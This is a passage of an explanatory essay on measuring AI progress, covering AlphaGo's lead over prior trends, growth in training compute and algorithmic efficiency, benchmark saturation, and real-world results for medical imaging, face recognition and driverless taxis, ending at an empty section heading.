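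Adjusting for hardware can understate AlphaGo's advance. Grace found that a doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points to earlier Go programs, and fewer at higher levels. Even without diminishing returns, Crazy Stone would have needed about twelve doublings, or 4,000 times its computing power, to gain the 1,200 points that separated it from the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The older programs could not have used DeepMind's machines nearly as well, so AlphaGo's ability to turn more hardware into better play was part of the advance.

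Brundage also used the relationship between hardware and strength to make a forecast. DeepMind's tests had allowed two seconds per move, and he extended the curve to roughly five minutes. The result was about 3,500 points, close to his estimate for Lee, without counting any improvements to the program. On the eve of the match, which AlphaGo won, he gave it a very good chance of winning.

The argument resumed when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021) published a long written conversation about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to develop as other industries have, with fast but mostly continuous growth. In his view, AlphaGo fits this picture because so few people had worked on Go that a large company could make quick gains that wouldn't be available in a field with heavy investment.

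Christiano calculated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's programs were. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the final AlphaGo Zero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. The table also applies his method to the published ratings of the earlier versions.

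| Version | Elo points above the 2012 program | Years' worth of progress | Years since 2012 | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 1,160 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 1,750 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (early 2017) | 2,870 | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero (late 2017) | 3,200 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Christiano then subtracted from AlphaGo Zero's 11-year lead, because at least two of those years came from the hardware it used during games and because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. He had first put the lead at about five years, then raised it to between seven and nine, and finally settled on about ten.

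Christiano and Yudkowsky were therefore both partly right. The program that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was about three years ahead of the trend without adjusting for its hardware, so it was not very surprising that programs overtook professionals when they did. DeepMind's further gains over the next two years were surprising. Christiano's final estimate put AlphaGo Zero a decade ahead of the trend, the same lead that Yudkowsky had prematurely claimed for a much weaker program.

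Yudkowsky did not accept that this made the results predictable. According to Christiano and colleagues, he worried that someone had looked for a measure that made the past look smooth, and he thought the step from 5-*dan* amateur to top professional in four years was enormous. Later in the conversation, he told Christiano that "trend lines permit anything". He could not remember researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat the strongest players.

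Christiano replied that the rate of progress he used came from a graph that predated AlphaGo. He also thought the victory had been easy to foresee after a paper on Go networks by Chris Maddison and colleagues, some of whom went on to build AlphaGo. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so at the time, and neither of them produced a record of it during the exchange. This is a gap in Christiano's case. Grace's report shows that the one-stone-a-year trend existed before AlphaGo, but not that people who knew the trend used it to predict the victory.

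Memory is unreliable on the other side as well. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given AlphaGo only a 20 per cent chance against Lee. Readers pointed out that the forecast on Good Judgment Open had been about 65 per cent. He replied that he had meant only the superforecasters, not everyone on the site.

### How long programs took to pass through the human range

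Progress can also be measured by how long machines take to go from the level of weak human performers to that of the best. AI Impacts estimated that this took three years for ImageNet. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated more than 30 years. Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest and became superhuman in 2017.

This tenfold difference comes largely from the choice of starting point. In Go, the range starts with someone who has just learned the rules. For ImageNet, it started with the median of five adults who had recognised objects all their lives but had never used the list of categories. A closer equivalent in Go would be a player with many years of practice. The next table shows how the crossing time shrinks as the starting level rises.

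| Starting level in Go | Programs reached it | Time until superhuman play in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | By 1987 | 30 years or more |
| 6 *kyu* amateur | About 1997 | 20 years |
| 4- to 5-*dan* amateur | About 2012 | 5 years |
| Fan Hui, a professional | October 2015 | Less than 2 years |

The upper end is also uncertain. Grace dated superhuman play to 2017 because Ke Jie lost three games to AlphaGo in May and the October version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. By the Elo formula, the October version would be stronger than Ke even if the May version normally won only about 11 per cent of its games against him. The ring attack on KataGo shows that results against one opponent do not always predict results against another, but nothing suggests that this was a problem here.

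Brundage argued from AlphaGo's hardware tests that if hardware alone can take a program from amateur to professional level, people may occupy only a narrow band on the scale of possible skill. How quickly programs cross that band then depends on how suddenly someone increases the effort. He thought that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with faster machines, the first version might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. Programs that played Atari games were similarly near the human level for only a short time, around 2014 and 2015.

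In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that these crossing times would keep getting shorter, as he believed they had between chess and Go. Christiano also expected them to shorten, from decades in board games to years in tasks such as competition mathematics, so shorter crossing times would not be evidence for one view over the other.

### Training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, rose far faster than the strength of Go programs. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known systems that had used a lot of computing for their time. It gave the estimates in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

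Where a paper gave too little detail to count operations, OpenAI used

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × days × share of peak speed achieved

AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two GPUs with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s each. OpenAI assumed that the GPUs ran at a third of this speed, which puts the training compute at 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or nearly 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gives a similar figure, 0.0054. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three.

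AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much. The doubling time follows from

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂(growth factor)

A 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18.2 doublings. AlexNet won its contest in autumn 2012 and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, about 61 months later. Dividing 61 by 18.2 gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, the figure OpenAI published. Even if the estimate for AlexNet were three times too low and the one for AlphaGo Zero three times too high, compute would have grown 33,000-fold and the doubling time would be only slightly longer, at 4.1 months.

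The choice of systems matters more.

| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.006 | 1 |
| DQN | 2013 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |
| VGG | 2014 | 0.1 | 20 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 2015 | 0.12 | 20 |
| Google's translation network | 2016 | 79 | 14,000 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 0.09 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1,700 | 300,000 |

Some of the most influential systems of the period used little computing. DQN used about a two-hundredth as much as AlexNet. The transformer, the network design on which later language models are based, came out in the same year as AlphaGo Zero and used only 15 times as much as AlexNet. VGG and ResNet used about the same amount, yet ResNet was much more accurate, so more computing alone cannot explain the progress on ImageNet.

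OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The largest training runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, then researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew less optimistic conclusions from the same figures. Carey pointed out that computing power per dollar was growing four to twelve times more slowly than the computing power used in record systems. Spending had to rise to make up the difference, so he expected the trend to last at most about two and a half years. Garfinkel added that if the achievements of these years had required 300,000 times as much computing, each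 increase had produced less progress than people had assumed.

A simple calculation supports Carey's point about cost. Compute grew about tenfold a year. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, spending has to grow about sevenfold a year to sustain that pace. If a run now uses hardware worth $5 million, the hardware for a run would be worth $250 million after two years and $1.8 billion after three. After little more than six years, it would exceed the entire trillion-dollar hardware budget.

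Growth slowed but remained fast. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, some of whom founded the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the training compute of more than a hundred systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since around 2010. At that rate, compute would have grown about 1,150-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaGo Zero was far above the general trend for its time. In 2024 Epoch AI put the growth at four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. The faster pace measured for 2012 to 2017 thus came partly from comparing a modest system at the start with an extreme one at the end.

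### Getting the same result with less computing

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given result. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained later networks until they matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet and compared the number of operations needed. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which meant the number had halved about every 16 months. At the same number of operations per second, training that took Krizhevsky's two GPUs five to six days would have taken them about three hours with the new network.

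Hernandez and Brown's method gives a controlled measure of progress in methods, because the task and the required accuracy stay the same and faster chips do not affect the count. Over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a halving every 16 months corresponds to a 14-fold reduction in the computing needed. That is substantial, but tiny next to the 300,000-fold rise in computing. The method understates what better designs contributed, because it measures only how much less computing an old result needs. AlexNet could not have reached ResNet's accuracy with any realistic amount of extra computing.

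Go shows the same combination. KataGo used less computation, but only after DeepMind's large budgets. Forecasters who extrapolated from Go programs written by one or two people did not allow for a company that would increase spending, staff and hardware at once.

### Learning from as few games as a person

These programs used large amounts of experience as well as computing power. People were far more sample-efficient, meaning they needed far less experience to reach a given level.

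In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They told respondents that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. The median estimate was about 17 and a half years, or roughly 2034, for an even chance of this happening.

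AlphaGo Zero did not come close to meeting the condition. It played 4.9 million games in its first run, almost a hundred times Lee's total, and about halfway through that run it overtook the version that had beaten him. No published program appears to have met the condition by October 2026 either. There has also been little reason to try since DeepMind retired AlphaGo, because a program can easily play more games against itself.

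The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because Lee also studied other people's games, and strong players spend hours analysing a single game. But AlphaGo's original policy network learned from 160,000 human games, about three times Lee's total, and without search it was still weaker than Crazy Stone.

Atari games provide better evidence of improvement. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames. The test actually allowed 100,000 decisions of four frames each, or just under two hours of play. The human expert in the DQN study had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had needed at least 46 hours. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, directly contradicted Christiano's expectation of steady progress. At the least, it shows that the large gap in practice time between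 DQN and people was not inherent to reinforcement learning.

### How long newer tests have lasted

Progress on tests remained hard to forecast in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, 14 months after the launch, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original set with a corrected one of 43 problems in June 2026, but mistakes in a few problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

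Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for Astra in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects every model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. By the higher score, the test was almost completely solved in less than six months. The standard score, which allows a fair comparison between models, left more than a third of the test unsolved.

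By comparison, networks took five years from the first ImageNet contest to pass Karpathy's score. Developers had far larger budgets for the newer tests, which probably explains part of the difference. A low score when a test is released is now a poor predictor of scores a year later.

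## Image recognition in clinics, identity checks and cars

A high test score has practical value only if the system also works where people would pay for it. Image recognition has the longest record for checking this, because researchers began adapting ImageNet networks to medical images, faces and driving soon after 2012. In each field, someone claimed early on that machines matched people or soon would, and people have since used the systems for years.

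### Eye disease and skin cancer

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google took a successor of GoogLeNet that had already been trained on ImageNet and trained it further on about 128,000 photographs of the retina, graded by 54 eye doctors. They tested it on new photographs, using the majority verdict of a panel of ophthalmologists as the correct answer.

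Medical tests need two measures of accuracy:

sensitivity = sick people flagged / all sick people

specificity = healthy people cleared / all healthy people

The network outputs a score, and its developers choose the threshold above which a photograph counts as diseased. At one threshold, it had a sensitivity of 90.3 per cent and a specificity of 98.1 per cent. At a lower threshold, the figures were 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. If 80 of 1,000 photographs show disease, the first threshold finds 72 of them and raises about 17 false alarms, while the second finds 78 and raises about 61. At both thresholds, the network's performance was similar to that of the individual ophthalmologists.

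In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford reported on a network trained on about 129,000 pictures of skin conditions. They compared it with 21 dermatologists at telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from harmless moles. The correct answers came from biopsies, which are a better standard than a panel's opinion. The network did about as well as the dermatologists, who had to judge from a photograph without examining or questioning the patient. The Stanford group later reported that the network was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler was a useful clue in the training pictures but would be misleading elsewhere.

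### Why Thai clinics' photographs were rejected

Google next tested its eye system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The network found 97 per cent of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's human graders found 74 per cent, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). The network's specificity was slightly lower, at 96 per cent against the graders' 98. The comparison excluded photographs that were too poor to grade.

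Clinics cannot exclude their difficult patients in this way. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe how nurses used the system at eleven Thai clinics. Previously, a nurse had looked at each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The system could answer within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade.

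The main cause was lighting. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and so a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a screening room they could darken. The nurses also had many patients to photograph in a short time. Google had set a strict quality limit because a wrong all-clear could lead to someone losing their sight, so the system rejected some slightly blurred pictures that the nurses thought they could read. Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

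Rejected photographs can greatly reduce the share of cases a screening service identifies directly, even if the network is as accurate as before. Suppose the network finds 97 per cent of the cases among gradable photographs, rejects 21 per cent of all photographs, and disease is equally common in both groups. It then directly identifies only 0.97 × 0.79, or about 77 per cent, of all cases. Finding the cases among patients whose photographs were rejected depends on whether those patients make the trip to a specialist.

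A larger study in Thai clinics, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate on sight-threatening disease, keeping most of its laboratory accuracy. It referred 31.5 per cent of patients, including people with poor vision or unreadable photographs as well as those with disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how the system would do alone. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, considers the system's effect on care more important than its accuracy and notes that questions about that effect remained open, including whether patients who get an immediate answer are more likely to act on it.

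### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on medical images comes from MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, a program gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas. About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022; half were randomly assigned to this procedure and half to the usual one. Random assignment makes the comparison much stronger than the tests on stored photographs, because the two groups differed only by chance and in how radiologists read their mammograms.

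*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, in a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main measure was therefore how many women were diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, with a cancer that screening had missed or that had developed since. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

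| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The organisers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI support saved a great deal of work and was not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that AI support was better.

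The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it follows mostly from the extra cancers found at screening:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers), so screening caught about 80 per cent of the total. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without AI, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, or never. Most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes a real benefit more likely, but only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

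Newer software may not change this much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Several competing programs had almost the same overall accuracy, and the study suggests programs working alone may have reached a plateau. Some interval cancers grow quickly and may not be visible in the earlier image.

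### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). Those ten years have passed, and the same article reports that American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in person, cites a lower figure of $520,000 from the writer Deena Mousa, which is 48 per cent more than in 2015. He also quotes her finding that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025.

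The number of radiologists has risen too. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2016. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

By the end of March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI, 1,164 of them for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. Authorisation is weak evidence that a device outperforms doctors, because nearly all of these devices came through a route that asks the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Researchers at MIT linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials that followed patients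 forward in time, and in radiology the share was 0.3 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

Hinton's remark combined a forecast about accuracy with a conclusion about jobs. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Reading images took up only about 36 per cent of radiologists' time in a study of three Vancouver hospitals published in 2013. The rest went to tasks such as procedures, teaching and advising other doctors. If AI saved 44 per cent of the reading time, as in MASAI, a radiologist with that workload would gain about 16 per cent of the working day, and 19 per cent more patients would use it up. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* attributes the demand to an ageing population and to doctors' growing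 use of scans.

Inside Story notes that regulators and insurers sometimes insist on a human reader as well. Employment figures are therefore poor evidence about how well AI reads scans, but they are a strong reason not to infer that an occupation will end because a machine is accurate at one task.

### From matching faces to searching millions of them

Facebook researchers reported in 2014 that their network, DeepFace, had nearly reached human accuracy at face recognition. They tested whether it could tell if two pictures showed the same person, using Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs of public figures. DeepFace was right on 97.35 per cent of 6,000 pairs and people on 97.53 per cent, a difference of about eleven pairs.

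This human baseline came from photographs cropped tightly around the face. People scored 99.2 per cent with the uncropped pictures. They still scored 94.3 per cent with the face blacked out, because hair, clothes and background provided so many clues. The test did not measure how well trained specialists compare unfamiliar faces.

In a 2018 study in *PNAS*, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues asked professional face examiners whether each of 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The examiners had three months and could use their normal tools. The study scored people and algorithms by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

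| People (median) | AUC | Algorithm | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face examiners | 0.93 | Best of 2017 | 0.96 |
| People with exceptional memory for faces | 0.83 | Second of 2017 | 0.85 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 | 0.68 |

Algorithms improved from the level of students to that of professional examiners in two years. Some examiners still did better than the best algorithm, and twenty pairs are too few to rank the top performers reliably. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings, which suggests that examiners and the algorithm made different mistakes.

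Police and border officers usually need to search for a face among millions, which is harder than comparing two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many companies' algorithms on such searches, using photographs the companies cannot see. Its 2018 report found "massive gains in accuracy" since 2013, with algorithms from at least 28 developers beating the best one from 2013. By 2019, when the pictures were good portraits, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches through 12 million people. But for at least 5 per cent of images, correct and false matches received similar scores, so a person had to decide.

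ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that by July 2024 the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent when NIST allowed one false match per 1,000 searches. This measure is stricter than the 2019 one because the right person has to score above a fixed threshold. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its newest entry made over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry, but does not state the error rate.

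Even a system with a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an airport checks 100,000 travellers a day against a list of wanted people, and ten of them are on it. With NEC's figures, the system would flag nearly all ten, along with about 100 innocent travellers, so about ten in every eleven alarms would be false.

The average also hides differences between groups. In a separate 2019 report, NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched photographs of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photographs of white people. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, so the mix of faces in the training data probably explains part of the difference. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

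Face recognition is less reliable when the pictures are poor. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a program matched a blurred frame from a shop camera to his driving licence photograph. The tests on good portraits did not show how often poor pictures would lead to false matches. Police had also treated the match as much stronger evidence than it was. Under a 2024 settlement, they may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone.

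### Driverless taxis

In September 2012, around the time AlexNet won its contest, Google co-founder Sergey Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, now a separate company called Waymo, opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years later than Brin had promised. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021, but it abandoned the plan.

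Besides recognising objects, a self-driving car has to judge distances, predict what other people will do and choose a safe path, many times a second. Waymo adds laser scanners, radar and detailed maps to its cameras, so its service is not a direct product of the networks that won the ImageNet competition.

Once Waymo's robotaxi service worked, it grew quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 in early 2026. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts it in 15 markets by the end of 2026. These figures come from the company, but California's regulator publishes its own data. Hubbard (2026) uses that data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The rides show demand for the service, but nearly half the miles carried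 no passenger, so its profitability remains uncertain.

It is difficult to measure whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because people and companies report crashes differently. Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of every crash that driverless-car companies reported from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

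| Who measured | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | With injuries | 81% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | With injuries | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | With serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer |

The two injury figures agree closely, although the institute used a different method and an earlier period, but it relied on Waymo's own mileage data. Its figure of 68 per cent is based on 64 crashes, and chance variation in that count alone gives a range of roughly 59 to 75 per cent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven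 little.

Much of the remaining risk comes from other drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. In Waymo's newer data, 88 of about 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures probably understate how well its cars drive.

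The comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so the gap would be smaller for a careful driver. Deaths are still too rare to compare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate they would have about three over Waymo's whole distance. These results don't apply to other companies, and nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates because they don't publish their mileage.

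The human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in 2025. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to three cars that drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 and another that tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because of similar failures. It had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. It stopped its service in parts of Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets.

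Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents that led to the ban, so they hardly affect the crash statistics, but they matter because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane could kill several workers at once. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. A failure that occurs once in ten million miles would rarely have been seen in 2022 but would occur every few weeks in a fleet of thousands.

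### Years or decades

Liability helps to explain why companies moved slowly. A person using a driver-assistance system is still responsible for the car, but a driverless taxi has no driver, so responsibility falls on its operator. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to end both companies' programmes.

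Products came sooner where mistakes did little harm or a person could take over. In November 2017, little more than three years after DeepFace, Apple began selling a phone that its owner could unlock by face. The owner holds the phone at a convenient distance and can type a code if recognition fails, so Apple avoided many of the conditions that make police searches difficult. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to decide without a doctor whether a diabetic patient should see an eye specialist. That was less than a year and a half after Google's laboratory result, though a different company had developed the system over many years. A person still had to examine patients whose photographs were unreadable.

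| Use | Early claim | Later use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Google's 2016 test | Decisions without a doctor, 2018 | Under 2 years |
| Face recognition | DeepFace, 2014 | Unlocking phones, 2017 | 3 years |
| Driving | Brin's 2012 promise | Public taxis in one city, 2020 | 8 years |
| Driving | Brin's 2012 promise | 500,000 rides a week, 2026 | 14 years |
| Radiology without radiologists | Hinton's 2016 forecast | None by 2026 | Over 10 years |

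These intervals support the argument that laboratory success leads to real products within years, but they depend heavily on what counts as use. The interval for driverless cars is eight years if it ends with the Phoenix launch, but it is still open if the standard is a car that can drive wherever a person can. Early products often succeeded by limiting the task to conditions that suited the system, such as good lighting, mapped streets or a cooperative user. Extending them to the remaining cases has taken much longer, and it is hard to predict how long from a score on the narrower task.

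## What investment, revenue and adoption data show

Most of the money in deep learning has gone into phones, search engines, data centres and, since late 2022, chatbots, with a small part going to medical scans and driverless taxis. People who call deep learning a commercial success may mean that companies spent heavily on researchers, that they spent heavily on chips and buildings, that customers bought the resulting products, or that those customers measurably benefited. Any of these can happen without the others. A company can pay millions for a team that has no product, and a free translation service can help many people without earning anything.

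### Early products

In 2012 Google put a neural network into voice search on Android phones. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues report in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that the network got 12.3 per cent of words wrong, compared with 16.0 per cent for Google's best older system, which had learned from far more recordings.

In May 2013, about seven months after AlexNet's victory, Google let users search their own photos for things like sunsets without labelling the photos first. Chuck Rosenberg wrote on the company's research blog that networks similar to AlexNet had achieved twice the average precision of the other methods his team had tried.

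Bloomberg reported in October 2015 that a neural system called RankBrain was helping to rank Google's search results. RankBrain turns words into lists of numbers, which lets the search engine relate a query it has never received before to similar ones. According to Google, about 15 per cent of each day's queries were new, and within months RankBrain had become the third most important of hundreds of ranking signals.

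In September 2016 Google moved Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) claims that the new method reduced translation errors by 60 per cent on average. Nobody counted errors to get this figure. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the researchers calculated

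error reduction = (neural score − old score) / (human translators' score − old score)

In Chinese-to-English translation, the neural network scored 4.26, compared with 3.69 for the old system and 4.64 for human translators. The network closed 60 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators. The raters saw isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news articles, so the figure may not hold for long documents.

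Running networks for so many users was expensive. Google calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, neural speech recognition would double the computing demand on its data centres. It therefore designed its own chip, the TPU, which went into use in 2015. The TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of the time, according to a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues. Designing a chip pays off only with heavy use, so this decision is good evidence that Google had come to rely on neural networks. The amount of money the networks earned is unknown, because Google gave these services away, sold advertising and did not break down its revenue by method.

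### Paying for researchers

In December 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever auctioned their company, DNNresearch, which consisted of the three of them and had no product. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid by email, and that Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google.

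Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Neither company announced the price, but press reports put it between $400 million and about $650 million. DeepMind had published its Atari results but had no significant product on sale. Google made a profit of about $12.9 billion in 2013, so even the highest reported price was about 5 per cent of that year's profit.

Such prices are better evidence about what well-informed buyers expected than about the technology itself, because the bidders had all seen the same few results. A company may also hire researchers mainly to keep them from a competitor, which can make sense even if it doubts they will ever produce anything profitable.

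### Chip sales and capital spending

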